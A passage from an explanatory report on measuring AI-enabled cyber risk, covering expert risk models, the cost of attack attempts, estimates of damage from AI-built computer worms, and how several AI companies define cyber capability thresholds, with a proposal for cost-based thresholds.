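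In the models' estimates, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the work, defends the method because it shows where experts disagree, which a single guess about total risk would not. Krys, one of the researchers, thinks the method's main limitation is probably its reliance on two benchmarks, and doubts that one can infer much from such scores about the impact of a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

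Measured costs could replace some of the experts' guesses, particularly about the number of attempts, for which they had little evidence. At $20 an attempt, the crew with $1 million could afford 50,000 attempts, far more than about ten people could follow up. Researchers would then know that staff, not tokens, set the limit, and could ask experts the narrower question of how many victims ten people can handle.

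Cost would be less useful for estimating damage from computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, because the attacker pays almost nothing for infections after the first. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI, asked a small sample of experts what would happen if AI systems that could build such worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI describes all the estimates as highly uncertain.

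### What companies' thresholds measure

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks, most of them voluntary, in 2025. In early 2026, Irregular summarised how three of these companies treat cyberattacks.

OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or that can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. As Irregular describes it, the level is defined by ability, with no threshold for price, number of targets or the user's skill. A model that could write such an exploit would reach the level whether it cost $10 or $100,000 to do so. A model that made simple break-ins at poorly defended companies 100 times cheaper might not reach it. OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex at this level as a precaution, without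 conclusive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack.

Irregular describes Anthropic's thresholds as comparable and based on similar criteria, so they too seem to concern ability more than cost.

Google DeepMind's levels depend on how far attackers could use a model to cause severe harm. Cost and scale can matter under this definition, since many cheap attacks can add up to severe harm, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify how cheap the attacks must be or how many it would take. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro by counting the challenges it solved, although the cost scores that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed would have suited this kind of threshold better.

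Irregular argues that early frameworks put too much weight on whether a model could carry out an attack alone. A model can fail to complete any attack and still make the most expensive stage cheap for a human attacker. Murray and colleagues make the broader criticism that companies measure abilities instead of risk, so they can't tell how much their safeguards reduce risk. Yuan and Murphy (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, explore thresholds based on Bayesian networks, the type of probability model that Murray and colleagues used.

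A company could also set a threshold in dollars of expected damage, but it would have to know how much damage cybercrime already does. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* examined 27 estimates and noted that security vendors may have commercial reasons to exaggerate. If the true figure could be $100 billion or $500 billion, nobody could detect a $10 billion increase caused by a new model.

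A threshold based on cost would be easier to test. For example, a company might add safeguards if a beginner could break into a monitored network of a specified kind for less than $1,000, including the cost of failed attempts. The amount would be somewhat arbitrary, and the test would need both real beginners and active defenders. The company would also have to recheck models it had already released, because a fall in token prices could bring the cost of an attack below $1,000 even if the model hadn't changed.
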